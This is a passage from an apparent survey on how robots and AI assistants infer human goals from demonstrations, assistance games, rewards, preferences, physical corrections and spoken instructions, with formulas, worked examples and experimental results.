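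The second experiment also had 60 participants, two of whom the researchers dropped. Participants crossed a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles, where each colour was either safe or lost them 2 points. Again, some only had to cross, while others knew that another person would watch them and then apply the lesson to a new grid. People who were showing spent more of their time on coloured tiles once they had reached one (87% against 82%) and visited a more even mix of colours. They also returned to earlier squares 1.38 times on average, against 0.10 times for the others. Circling on safe tiles doesn't help a person cross the grid, but it clearly shows an observer that the tiles are safe. The two groups still won about the same number of points.

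The researchers then gave these paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which infers a reward function from behaviour. The algorithm assumed that everyone was simply doing the task, yet it recovered the true rewards better from people who were showing the task than from people who were only doing it. Teaching can therefore help a robot even when its algorithm doesn't account for being taught. Ho and colleagues left open how much more a robot would learn if its algorithm did. They also asked their participants to teach and paid them according to how well another person learned, so the results provide little evidence about whether people would do the same for a robot without being asked.

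### Games in which only the person knows the goal

In these experiments, the learner watches first and acts afterwards. A household robot usually has to learn while it is helping. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes this situation as a game, which later papers call an assistance game. The person and the robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but the reward depends on a goal, θ, that only the person can observe. They do best by finding a pair of strategies that maximises the expected total reward

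E[ Σ γᵗ × *r*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*ᴴ, *aₜ*ᴿ; θ) ]

where *sₜ* is the state of the world at step *t*, the two *a*'s are what the person and the robot do, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The person and the robot share a reward, so she loses too if the robot misunderstands what she wants and acts on that mistake. This gives her a reason to teach it. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that she may accept a lower reward now to give the robot more information. A robot that interprets her actions pragmatically, as chosen partly to teach it, can therefore learn more from them than if she were working alone.

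This reasoning threatens never to end, because she has to consider what the robot believes, the robot has to consider what she thinks it believes, and so on. The 2016 paper showed that a best pair of strategies can always be found without it, provided that both sides are perfectly rational and can agree on their strategies before they start. People don't hold such meetings with their robots. Fisac and colleagues dropped that requirement by using the formula for a person who usually picks the better option, with one change:

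P(*a*ᴴ | *s*, *b*, *a*ᴿ; θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(*s*, *b*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ))

Here *b* is the robot's current belief about the goal, and Q is the total reward the pair can expect from this point on. The person's choice now depends on how it will change the robot's belief. The robot uses this same formula as the likelihood when it updates *b* by Bayes' rule. Since Q depends on how the robot updates its belief, and the update depends on Q, the solution has to be a fixed point. The person in this model teaches only as far as a better-informed robot will help her more.

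Fisac and colleagues tried this in a simulated kitchen. A person wants soup, but the robot starts out believing that she wants salad. Only the salad needs chopped spinach. The person takes the same actions with a literal robot and a pragmatic one, and on her second turn she waits. The literal robot assumes that she acts as if the robot already knew the recipe, and it doesn't work out what she wants. The pragmatic robot reasons that if she wanted salad, she would have added the spinach to let it know. It concludes that she wants soup, and they finish the meal.

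With four possible recipes and no initial favourite, the success rates depended on how reliable the simulated person was.

| Reliability of the person | Person ignores the robot's beliefs, robot reads literally | Person teaches, robot reads pragmatically |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

The columns differ in both the person and the robot, so the table can't show how much of the improvement comes from the person's teaching and how much from the robot's interpretation of it. In the right-hand column, the robot also had exactly the right model of the person, but it still gained little when she was very unreliable.

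### What it costs to solve the game

The 2016 solution turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard kind of planning problem in which some relevant information is hidden from the planner. At every step, the planner has to choose what the person would do under each goal she might have. With five possible actions and ten possible goals, there are nearly ten million combinations for a single step, not counting the robot's own options.

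*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the person knows everything in the game, including the goal. The method also works when she isn't perfectly rational. It made larger games solvable, and in these the person again taught and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching. But the robot still has to plan over every belief it might hold. POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method, and Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their own version remains intractable in general.

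### When one round is enough

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) look for games in which the robot can avoid most of that work. Their robot models only three simpler players.

| Player | How it behaves |
|---|---|
| H0, a person | Works towards her goal as if she were alone |
| R1, a robot | Assumes that the person is H0, and so reads her literally |
| H2, a person | Anticipates how R1 will respond, and so teaches |
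| R3, the actual robot | Assumes that the person is H2, and so reads her pragmatically |

The example is a building task with two possible shapes. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person adds one more, then the robot adds another. The low shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

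Suppose the person puts her block at the side. Someone working alone on the low shape would have had to do that. Someone working alone on the tall shape could have started with either block, so she would have done it half the time. If *b* is the robot's initial belief in the low shape, the most that a literal reader can believe in it afterwards is

*b* / (*b* + ½(1 − *b*)) = 2*b* / (1 + *b*)

Making the person more rational doesn't help, because the formula already assumes that she never makes a mistake. The robot will build the low shape only if its belief in that shape passes 1/2, and the belief can't get that high when *b* is below 1/3. At *b* = 0.2 the belief can reach only 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person puts her own block on top instead, the robot takes that as proof of the tall shape and adds the missing block at the side. Nothing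 she can do will get her the low shape. Lazarski and Fisac call this robot incorrigible, meaning that the person can't correct it in time.

The ceiling doesn't apply to a pragmatic reader because H2 cares about what happens next. Suppose *b* is 0.2 and R1 is somewhat unreliable (β = 1). The expected scores are then as follows.

| Person's move | If she wants the low shape | If she wants the tall shape |
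|---|---|---|
| Block at the side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Block on top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

The two moves were equally good for someone who wanted the tall shape and worked alone. Now the top is better for her, because it leaves R1 less uncertain about what to add. A fully rational H2 therefore puts the block on top whenever she wants the tall shape and at the side whenever she wants the low one. When R3 sees a block at the side, it becomes certain of the low shape, whatever it believed before.

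This depends on R1 being unreliable. If R1 always chose what it thought best, it would complete the tall shape after either move, and H2 would have no reason to prefer one. The person also has to be reliable. At *b* = 0.2, with β at 1 for R1, the same formulas give R3 a belief in the low shape of only 0.31 if the person's β is 1, 0.71 if it is 5, and 0.95 if it is 10. When R1 is more reliable and *b* is below 1/3, the difference between H2's moves shrinks exponentially, so the person has to be correspondingly more consistent.

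Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible pair of strategies for the whole game when two conditions hold. First, no move is among H2's best moves for more than one goal. Second, the pair can make any of those best moves and still get as much total reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start. They call such games action-separable. Their algorithm checks both conditions and, if they hold, finds the solution in time proportional to the product of the number of goals, the number of human actions and the number of robot actions.

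The conditions are demanding. Each goal needs its own move, so there can't be more goals than moves the robot can tell apart. The building task has two of each. The conditions exclude games in which the person must give something up to make herself clear, although the possibility of such sacrifices was one of the original reasons for studying assistance games. They also exclude games in which her best move only narrows the goals down, a case left for later work.

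Their tests are curves computed for the two shapes, with no human participants. Across the range of starting beliefs, the literal reader's belief levels off at the ceiling, while the pragmatic reader's approaches 1 as the person becomes more rational. From a starting belief of 0.01, the literal ceiling is about 0.02, but the pragmatic reader can still become nearly certain. The curves confirm the mathematics for a person who behaves like H2, but they do not show that real people behave that way.

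Earlier work proved that literal reading is more robust to errors about whether the person is teaching. Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives the person more control over the outcome, however accurate its model, because it responds more to what she does. This is true when the person knows how the robot will interpret her actions. But someone who behaves like H0 and wants the tall shape will put her block at the side half the time, and R3 will then confidently build the low one. If people want the low shape one time in five and all behave like H0, the literal robot builds the right shape 80% of the time and the pragmatic robot 60%.

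## What do people mean by rewards, labels and corrections?

Whether a robot should read its owner literally or pragmatically depends on what people do when they train something. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested two hypotheses. The first is that a reward is reinforcement, something the learner wants, which the teacher arranges so that the learner gets the most by behaving as she wishes. The second is that a reward is communication, a sign that the learner's last action was correct. For example, parents who give a toddler candy for using the toilet might expect him to conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get candy (reinforcement) or that the toilet is the right place to go (communication).

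Both hypotheses predict the same rewards when the lesson is a single action, such as pressing a lever, but different rewards when the learner has to take several steps in order.

### The dog that never gets home

Each hypothesis assumes a different learner. A reward maximiser values an action by the feedback it brings now plus the most it could collect afterwards:

Q(*sₜ*, *aₜ*) = *fₜ* + max E[γ*fₜ₊₁* + γ²*fₜ₊₂* + …]

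Here *f* is the teacher's feedback, positive or negative, and γ is the discount factor. The learner takes whichever action has the highest Q. A sign reader instead uses Bayes' rule to work out which policy, π*, the teacher has in mind:

P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × Π P(*fᵢ* | *sᵢ*, *aᵢ*, π*)

The system then takes the action most likely to be correct. In the simplest version, it expects a reward when its action matches π* and a punishment when it doesn't.

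Suppose a dog has to walk four steps along a path to the house. Its owner praises it for each of the first three steps (worth 0.5), gives it a biscuit for going in (worth 1), and does nothing when it steps back. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, going straight home is worth 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.41 + 0.73, or about 2.08. Stepping forward and back for ever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.81), or about 2.63, so a dog that maximises reward will do that and never go in.

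A sign reader has no reason to do this. Suppose Fido has three possible moves from a tile and thinks his owner praises a correct move 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. After he is praised once for a move, his estimate of the probability that it was correct rises from 0.33 to 0.82, and after a second time it rises to 0.98. Once he knows the correct move on each tile, he walks home, because he would learn almost nothing from hearing the same praise again.

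An owner who suspected that Fido was maximising reward could reward him only for going in, or scold him for every step back. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews a general remedy that engineers call potential-based shaping. The designer gives each place a fixed score, and each step adds a reward equal to the new place's discounted score minus the old place's score. Going back then loses about as much as going forward gained, so a loop brings no net gain and the best policy stays the same. Ho and colleagues looked at whether ordinary teachers do anything similar.

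### How people trained the dog

The task used nine tiles. A path ran up one side and along the top to the house, and a garden filled the remaining corner. In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online (after one exclusion) watched 24 different dogs take one step each. They responded on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, nothing and praise to a few treats (+1).

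The researchers added up the feedback a dog would receive on a six-step loop that followed the path, cut down through the garden and returned to the start. The total was 1.20 on average. Participants also said which mixtures of treatment they thought a dog would accept, and 35 of the 39 thought it would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing at all. Based partly on each participant's own answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop worth repeating.

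One group of 15 people labelled correct actions, but another group of 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house, which makes looping even easier. Ho and colleagues suggest that the second group may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, an earlier report on the experiment by Ho, Littman and colleagues, found only one person whose feedback suited a reward maximiser.

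Physical feedback, such as a shock or a biscuit, seems more like reinforcement than words do, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 80 people, split evenly between a physical scale and a verbal one. Of the 40 who could use only physical rewards and punishments, 36 created loops, as did 35 of the 40 who could use only praise and scolding.

The second set of experiments gave people one dog that improved on a fixed schedule, whatever they did. Among 37 people who trained it for eight days, the loop still earned 0.67 on the last day, although the dog had by then performed perfectly for two days. Another 41 people saw seven perfect days in a row. The rewards they gave shrank until the loop earned 0.19, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. This result is the most favourable to the reinforcement hypothesis, because weaning a learner off rewards also removes the loop.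 Ho and colleagues point out, however, that teachers who wanted to remove the loop could easily have made it unprofitable, and that these teachers were still rewarding every correct step along the path.

In the third set of experiments, the learner responded to the feedback. Each of the three experiments had 180 participants, divided among four algorithms that maximised reward and two that read the feedback as signs. Participants pressed one of five buttons after each step, over ten game days of at most ten steps each. In the first experiment, the dog moved at random a fifth of the time, and in the second it never did. The third experiment replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without treading mud onto a white carpet.

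In all three experiments, people taught every kind of learner to stay on the path, but they were much better at getting the sign readers to the goal than the reward maximisers, which tended to stay on the path collecting praise. The reward maximisers' teachers saw this but did not cut the rewards for intermediate steps any more than the other teachers did. In the first experiment, teachers gave slightly larger rewards to the algorithms that could plan ahead, which were the best at exploiting them. Simulated teachers who rewarded only arrival and punished wrong turns eventually taught all six algorithms, so the task was possible.

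Ten short days of training a cartoon dog may be too few for a teacher to discover what has gone wrong, and none of the learners was presented as a robot. Ho and colleagues also accept that the two uses of reward can mix. Praise probably works as a sign of correctness partly because it is pleasant, and few people would understand a code in which shocks meant "well done". Still, the experiments give a designer good reason to doubt that maximising an untrained person's rewards is safe.

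### Punishment as a message

The effect of feedback also depends on how the learner interprets it. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) describes a student, Allen, whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. After Allen graduates, the mentor stops reading his work, but Allen keeps writing clearly. If he had been writing that way to earn praise, he would eventually have stopped. The paper argues that Allen took the praise as information about which sentences were good, which remained useful after the praise ended.

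If punishment also conveys information, it should be able to work without causing harm. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments on what people expect of punishment. People expected a harmless punishment that carried a message to work as well as a harmful one, and in some situations they preferred it. They also looked for the message in a punishment, and expected the recipient to learn more when the message was easier to infer.

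Mott and Solomon (2025) found that people think different punishments send different messages. Some recipients mistook a punishment aimed at what they had done for one aimed at who they were, or the reverse. Predictions about the recipients' future behaviour depended on what the recipients believed, not on the punishment they actually received.

These findings are mostly about expectations, and a message may not be enough to change behaviour. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* gives its main finding in its title. One way to reconcile the results is that people can learn from a message what others want without gaining a reason to do it, while a fine gives them a reason. A person tempted to free-ride on a group may already know what the group wants. A robot built to serve its owner is more like Allen, who has the motive but lacks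 the information.

### Three meanings of "good"

Someone still has to decide what information a reward carries. Najar and Chetouani (2020) note in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* that in most systems the designer decides this in advance. The word "good" has a different meaning in each of three well-known algorithms.

| Algorithm | What "good" means | What the learner does with it |
|---|---|---|
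| TAMER | This action earns a high reward from the trainer | Predicts the trainer's reward for each action and takes the highest |
| Advise | This action is correct here | Weighs the "good" labels for an action against the "bad" ones |
| COACH | This action is better than what you usually do here | Makes the action more likely than it was |

In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) used the first meaning to train an agent to play Tetris. By its third game, it was clearing more than 50 lines on average. TAMER doesn't fall into Fido's loop because it compares only the next reward for each action. On the last tile, it would choose going in, which earns a biscuit, over stepping back, which earns nothing. But as Ho and colleagues observe, a learner this short-sighted can't generalise usefully to later actions.

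Advise comes from Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, who argue against converting feedback into rewards at all. They treat it as a direct label on the policy. If *C* is the probability that the trainer labels an action correctly, and Δ is the number of "good" labels for an action minus the number of "bad" ones, the probability that the action is correct is

*C*^Δ / (*C*^Δ + (1 − *C*)^Δ)

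With *C* at 0.9, two more "good" labels than "bad" ones give a probability of about 0.99.

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) introduced COACH, based on the observation that people judge a learner against its own recent behaviour. Its model of feedback is the advantage function

A^π(*s*, *a*) = Q^π(*s*, *a*) − V^π(*s*)

where Q^π is the value of taking action *a* and then carrying on with the current policy π, and V^π is the value of simply following π. An action that is far from the best can have a positive advantage if the learner usually does worse. The same action earns less as the learner improves, and eventually earns a rebuke. COACH uses each piece of feedback to decide which way, and how far, to shift the probability of the action.

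The learner must also know which action the trainer meant. Trainers take a moment to react, so COACH assigns their feedback to an earlier step. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), the original version of COACH used a delay of six steps, or 0.2 seconds, while the paper's own task needed a delay of just over a second.

A small example shows how the three can learn different things from the same words. At one spot Fido can dig in the flowerbed, stand on the path or go into the house. His owner likes digging least and going into the house most. She says "good" when he does better than usual and "bad" when he does worse. At first he nearly always digs, so she says "good" each of the ten times he stands on the path. Later he mostly stands on the path and sometimes goes into the house. She now says "bad" four times when he stands on the path and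 "good" three times when he goes in.

Advise counts six more "good"s than "bad"s for standing on the path and three more for going into the house. If only one action can be correct, the odds favour the path by 729 to 1. TAMER averages the rewards, so it predicts a reward of 6/14, or 0.43, for the path and 1 for the house, and sends Fido in. COACH moves him from the flowerbed to the path in the first stage and from the path towards the house in the second.

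Now suppose Fido goes in on each of the next 20 visits and his owner, who has nothing to add, stays silent. COACH makes no change. If TAMER counts silence as a reward of zero, its prediction for the house falls to 3/23, or 0.13. Fido then goes back to standing on the path, having unlearned the task by doing it correctly without further reward.

COACH does best here because the example assumes the kind of owner it was designed for. If the owner said "good" whenever Fido was on the path, as 16 of the participants did, COACH would strengthen Fido's habit of standing there. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant called E-COACH converges whether the feedback expresses reward, advantage or agreement with a target policy. The proof for advantage assumes that the trainer reports the exact advantage every time, which real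 trainers probably don't do.

The dog experiments only partly support COACH's assumption. Teachers reduced their rewards as the dog improved. But after a week of perfect walking, the correct steps had zero advantage because they were what the dog usually did. Teachers still rewarded those steps with about 0.43 on average.

### Reading silence

The last example depended on what the owner's silence meant. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) starts from the fact that trainers use silence differently. Some praise correct actions and ignore mistakes, so their silence is a sign of a mistake. Others correct mistakes and take good behaviour for granted, so their silence is a sign of success.

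Their model describes a trainer's habits with two numbers, the chance that she withholds praise after a correct action and the chance that she withholds punishment after a wrong one. A third number allows for errors in her judgment. Ignoring such errors, suppose the learner is undecided about an action and the trainer says nothing.

| Trainer | Silent after a correct action | Silent after a wrong action | Chance that the action was correct, given silence |
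|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly praises | 10% | 90% | 0.10 |
| Mostly punishes | 90% | 10% | 0.90 |
| Does both equally | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |

The learner usually doesn't know its trainer's habits, so one of the paper's two algorithms infers them along with the task. It starts with a guess about the habits and uses it to estimate which behaviour the trainer wants. From that estimate, it works out how often she has been silent after actions that were probably correct and after ones that were probably wrong. It then revises its guess about her habits and repeats the process. If Fido's owner has often praised him on the path but has never scolded him, even in places that are wrong judging by her praise, he can conclude that she doesn't scold and that her silence in the flowerbed means "no".

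In user studies, trainers used a variety of strategies, and both algorithms learned simple tasks faster than methods that treated the feedback as a number. In those tasks, the learner chose one action for each situation, and the choice had no later consequences. The longer tasks used simulated trainers, which were built to follow the model. The method also assumes that a trainer's habits stay the same, but people training the dogs in Ho and colleagues' study became less generous over time. A trainer who stops giving feedback because the lesson is over could look like one who has stopped approving.

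### What a preference compares

A preference label avoids the question of silence, because the person always chooses one of two options. But the system still needs to know what she compared. The standard formula, described earlier for language models, assumes that she prefers the clip in which the robot collects more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, argue that people judge how good the robot's decisions were. Their measure is regret, counted from the clip's own starting point:

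regret = V*(start) − (reward in the clip + V*(end))

V* is the total reward that a perfect robot could still collect from a given position. The end of the clip matters because a robot can spend the clip getting into a good or bad position.

Suppose each step costs a robot 1 and reaching a door earns it 10.

| Clip | Reward collected | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| A: starts 4 steps from the door, walks 3 steps towards it | −3 | 0 |
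| B: starts 4 steps from the door, walks 3 steps away | −3 | 6 |
| C: starts 1 step from the door, backs off, returns and goes in | 7 | 2 |
| D: starts 10 steps from the door, walks 3 steps towards it | −3 | 0 |

Someone who compares rewards would be indifferent between A and B, which seems implausible. She would also strongly prefer C to D, because the robot in C reached the door. Someone who compares regret would prefer A to B. She would also prefer D to C, because the robot in D made no mistakes, while the one in C had a lucky start and dawdled.

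Knox and colleagues proved that, with unlimited preferences based on regret, a system can recover a reward function equivalent to the true one. They also showed that this can fail in several situations when preferences are based on collected reward. They then gathered people's preferences about clips from a small delivery game. Regret predicted these preferences better than collected reward did, and learning that assumed regret led to behaviour that suited people better. But people can easily see the best move in a game this simple. When they can't, they may judge a clip by what happened in it.

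If people judge by regret but the system assumes they judge by reward, it learns the wrong quantity. In the example, every step away from the door adds 2 to the regret, so the system would learn a "reward" of 0 for each step towards the door and −2 for each step away. These values rate individual moves without specifying that the robot was supposed to reach the door. If someone moved the door, a robot with the true reward could plan a new route, while one with these values would keep heading for the old place.

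The mistake can also bring back Fido's loop. Comparing clips of equal length reveals only differences between steps' rewards, so the rewards would explain the same choices equally well with 1.5 added to every step. A step towards the door would then earn 1.5 and a step away −0.5. A robot that maximised the total could step back and forth for ever, gaining 1 each round trip.

A follow-up by the same group, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023), found that the quantity learned by mistake is the advantage function of the best policy. Using this function as a reward often does little harm if the designer guards against one specific pitfall, and the paper offered this as a reason why the standard method works as well as it does. Having the robot take the action with the highest advantage at each step is simpler, though, and requires no planning. *Contrastive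 Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) also assumes that preferences reflect regret, and trains a policy directly from them without learning a reward function.

The dispute over whether comparisons reflect reward or regret makes no practical difference when a language model gives a single answer to a prompt. If developers treat the whole answer as one action, the two answers being compared have the same starting point and nothing comes after them, so the difference in regret equals the difference in reward. The two readings diverge when annotators compare parts of a longer task, such as a few steps by an agent that is still working.

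### Learning from a push

A robot can learn how well it did from praise and preferences. A correction also gives it information about what it should have done. For example, a person who pushes a robot arm shows it at least one place where she would rather it went. Najar and Chetouani distinguish these two kinds of feedback as evaluative and corrective.

If a robot arm treats a person's push as a disturbance, she may have to hold the arm in place for the whole task, and do so again the next time. In Bajcsy and colleagues' 2017 method, the robot scores a path using a weighted sum of features, such as the arm's height above the table or its distance from a person. The robot is given the features that might matter but not their correct weights, and it uses the push to revise its estimates of those weights.

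When someone pushes the arm, the robot first works out what path the push implies. It bends the rest of its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, because a person who moves the arm down for a second probably doesn't want it to jump straight back up. It then compares the features of the bent path, ξ_H, with those of its own plan, ξ_R, and changes the weights θ in proportion to the difference:

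θ_new = θ_old + α(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

Φ stands for the feature totals, and α sets how far one push can move the weights. The robot then plans a new path with the new weights and continues from where it is.

Suppose a robot carrying a cup gives no weight to height, and a person's push lowers the average height of its path from 0.40 to 0.25 metres. With α at 2, the weight on height falls from 0 to −0.3, so the robot now favours lower paths. It keeps its arm low for the rest of the task, even after the person lets go.

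The update approximates the Bayesian inference used for other signals. The robot keeps a single best estimate of the weights and assumes that the person pushes towards a path she likes better while straying no further from the robot's plan than necessary. A full solution would track every possible set of weights and plan for what future pushes might reveal, which would be far too slow for a moving arm. In a study with a real robot arm, people spent less effort and time correcting the robot when it learned from their pushes than when it yielded and then returned to its plan.

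The same formula also makes the robot learn from unintended parts of the push. An arm is hard to move precisely, so someone who pushes the cup down may also tilt it. If the tilt increases by 0.1, the robot gives tilting a weight of 0.2 and starts to tilt the cup on its own. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues addressed this in *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (2018). Their robot assumes that each push is meant to change a single feature, infers which one, and leaves the other weights alone. A person who wants to change two features therefore has to push more than once. If the person pushes for a reason that none of the robot's features describes, both methods will still wrongly change a weight.

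## What do people mean by spoken and written instructions?

When a person pushes a robot to correct it, the robot has to guess which feature she wanted to change. If she says "keep the cup lower" instead, it doesn't have to guess. But many instructions name an action without giving the reason for it. A listener can still infer some of the reason from how the speaker chose to describe the action.

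### The JetBlue flight

Suppose a traveller asks a booking assistant for "the JetBlue flight", which is also the most expensive one on the list. Her wording suggests that she likes JetBlue rather than high prices, because she could have said "the expensive flight". The flight alone would leave open whether she likes JetBlue, high prices or both. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, built a model that learns what people like from the words they use as well as from the option they ask for.

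In the model, the speaker picks her words *u* partly to get the best flight from the current list *M* and partly to describe her general preferences, θ:

P(*u* | θ, *M*) = α × P_action(*u* | θ, *M*) + (1 − α) × P_reward(*u* | θ)

P_action is the probability of those words if she only wants the assistant to pick out the right flight. P_reward is their probability if she wants to describe her tastes, whatever flights are on offer. The weight α measures how nearsighted she is, and Lin and colleagues set it to 0.5. The assistant uses the result as the likelihood in Bayes' rule.

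For example, suppose she likes either JetBlue or the comfort of expensive flights, and the assistant thinks both equally likely. Either taste would lead her to the same flight. If she only wanted to point it out, she would say "the JetBlue flight" half the time whichever taste she had. If she was describing her tastes, she would say it 80% of the time if she liked JetBlue and 10% of the time if she liked comfort. If she says it and α is 1, the assistant learns nothing about her taste. If α is 0, its belief that she likes JetBlue rises from 0.5 to 0.89. If α is 0.5, that belief rises only to 0.68, because she may have used the name just to identify the flight.

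To collect real requests, the researchers paired up online workers. One played the traveller and the other played the assistant. The traveller was given invented preferences about eight features, including airline, price and number of stops. In each round, both players saw three flights. In the first round, the traveller described the flight she wanted. After that, the assistant could guess or ask for another description. Both players earned points for correct guesses and lost them for wrong ones, so the traveller had a reason to say things that would help later. The dataset, FlightPref, has 2,568 messages from 813 games. Some messages only identified a flight by its price, while others listed every airline the traveller disliked.

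The test was how often the model's estimate of the preferences would select the best of three new flights.

| What the model learns from | Best flight chosen |
|---|---|
| The flight the words refer to | 52.8% |
| The words as a description of preferences | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |

Guessing would score 33%, and perfect information about three of the eight preferences, with none about the others, would score 60.2%. Most of the gain over the action-only model came from treating the words as a description of the traveller's preferences. The choice of flight became more useful in later rounds, because travellers kept mentioning the same few strong preferences, while each new choice gave evidence about all eight features. Using the better reading in each round would have brought the model to 62.9%, so a fixed α loses some accuracy when some people are describing their tastes and others are only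 identifying the flight they want.

The researchers evaluated the model on the 91 highest-scoring games, in which the players had understood each other best. A real traveller who wants one ticket and earns nothing for teaching the assistant may give fewer clues.

### Feedback in people's own words

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, let people say whatever they liked. One player had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes. The other player, the teacher, could see what each shape was worth and then sent chat messages. The 104 pairs played ten rounds each, and the teachers' feedback took three forms.

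| Example | Features it refers to | Rounds that included it |
|---|---|---|
| "Good job" | Those of the objects the robot just collected | 63% |
| "Top left would have been better" | Those of the objects in that corner | 6% |
| "I think Yellow is bad" | Yellow | 34% |

Teachers tended to start with descriptions and switch to praise as the learner improved.

The researchers' literal model uses standard software to score how positive or negative a message sounds. It then identifies which features the message refers to and infers values for them that would explain the tone. After "good job", for instance, it raises the estimated value of whatever the robot has just collected.

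This model misses a lot, because teachers often typed only "pink circles" or "top left". These messages have a neutral tone, so the model estimates that pink circles are worth about nothing. Sumers and colleagues therefore added two rules of thumb based on Grice's maxims. The first is to count a neutral mention as praise, since people leave out what they expect the listener to fill in. The second is that teachers mention what matters, so after each message the model lowers its estimates for the features the message left out.

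The researchers then had 148 new people each teach one of three artificial learners. On average, the literal model earned 34.7% of the highest possible score, and the model with the two rules earned 42.8%. The third learner, a neural network trained on the recorded games without any rules about language, earned 35.0%. Human learners had earned 44.3%, but they had the advantage of seeing their score after each round.

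The rules suit a game about collecting things, in which just mentioning objects usually means "get these". In other settings, a mention can be a warning, as when an owner shouts "the rug!" at a robot with muddy wheels.

### Instructions and descriptions

People can tell a listener what to do, or they can tell it what is good and let it decide. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, argue that the choice depends on the speaker's horizon, *H*, the number of decisions she expects the listener to make using what she says. Her words are worth

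U = (1/*H*) × U_now + (1 − 1/*H*) × U_later

where U_now is the reward the listener gets from the decision in front of it, and U_later is the average reward from decisions that she can't foresee.

The paper's example is a guide who advises tourists picking mushrooms. Each tourist takes one mushroom from every patch of three. Green adds 2 to a mushroom's value, red adds nothing and blue takes away 2. Spots add 1, stripes take away 1 and a plain cap changes nothing. The patch in front of them has a spotted red mushroom, a plain red one and a plain blue one. If the tourist takes the guide literally and picks at random when her words don't determine which mushroom to take, the average value per patch is as follows.

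| What the guide says | One patch | Two patches | Four patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| "Green is +2" | −0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 |

The instruction is perfect for this patch, but two thirds of other patches contain no spotted red mushroom. Once four patches are involved, the guide does best to describe a colour that isn't in the current patch.

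A listener can infer how far ahead a speaker was thinking from whether she gave an instruction or a description. An instruction suggests that she was thinking only of the present choice, so the listener should be careful about generalising from it. A description suggests that she was thinking further ahead. The paper's pragmatic reader considers several possible horizons and infers the speaker's along with the values.

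In the experiment, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues had 99 people (after exclusions) each advise 28 tourists visiting one, two or four patches. Participants chose their messages from menus of instructions and descriptions. They preferred instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for the rest, and 96 of the 99 used both. The researchers then measured how well different readers would do in new patches after each of the 2,772 messages.

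| Reader | Average reward in new patches |
|---|---|
| Literal | 0.79 |
| Pragmatic, assumes one patch | 0.83 |
| Pragmatic, assumes four patches | 0.91 |
| Pragmatic, knows the true number | 0.93 |
| Pragmatic, infers the number | 0.94 |

Inferring the horizon worked slightly better than knowing it. This can happen because people don't follow the theory exactly. For example, someone advising a tourist who has four patches to visit may still be thinking mostly about the first.

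The pragmatic reader that infers the horizon did 0.42 better than the literal reader on the 1,203 instructions but 0.07 worse on the 1,569 descriptions. Pragmatic reading helps with instructions because a literal reader learns nothing from "take the spotted red one" that it can use when that mushroom is missing. A pragmatic reader infers that the speaker thought that mushroom was better than the others in the patch, and so that spots are probably good and blue probably isn't.

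The loss on descriptions comes from wrongly modeling the speaker as someone who says whatever will lead to the best choices, whether or not it is true. Such a speaker would exaggerate, saying that spots are worth 2 when they are worth 1, to make sure the tourist notices. A reader that expects exaggeration can't take "spots are +1" at face value, so it still gives some probability to other values. But participants almost always told the truth, even when an exaggeration would have earned the tourist more, so the literal reader was right to believe them. The researchers suggest adding to the model Grice's maxim that speakers should not say what they believe to be false.

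In the earlier game with coloured shapes, by contrast, the pragmatic rules helped most with descriptions. Under those rules, the learner never doubted what teachers said. It only filled in a missing tone and drew conclusions from what teachers left out. Whether pragmatic reading helps therefore depends on which habits of speech the designer assumes, and the designer can check each assumption against what people actually say.

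### Forks for three

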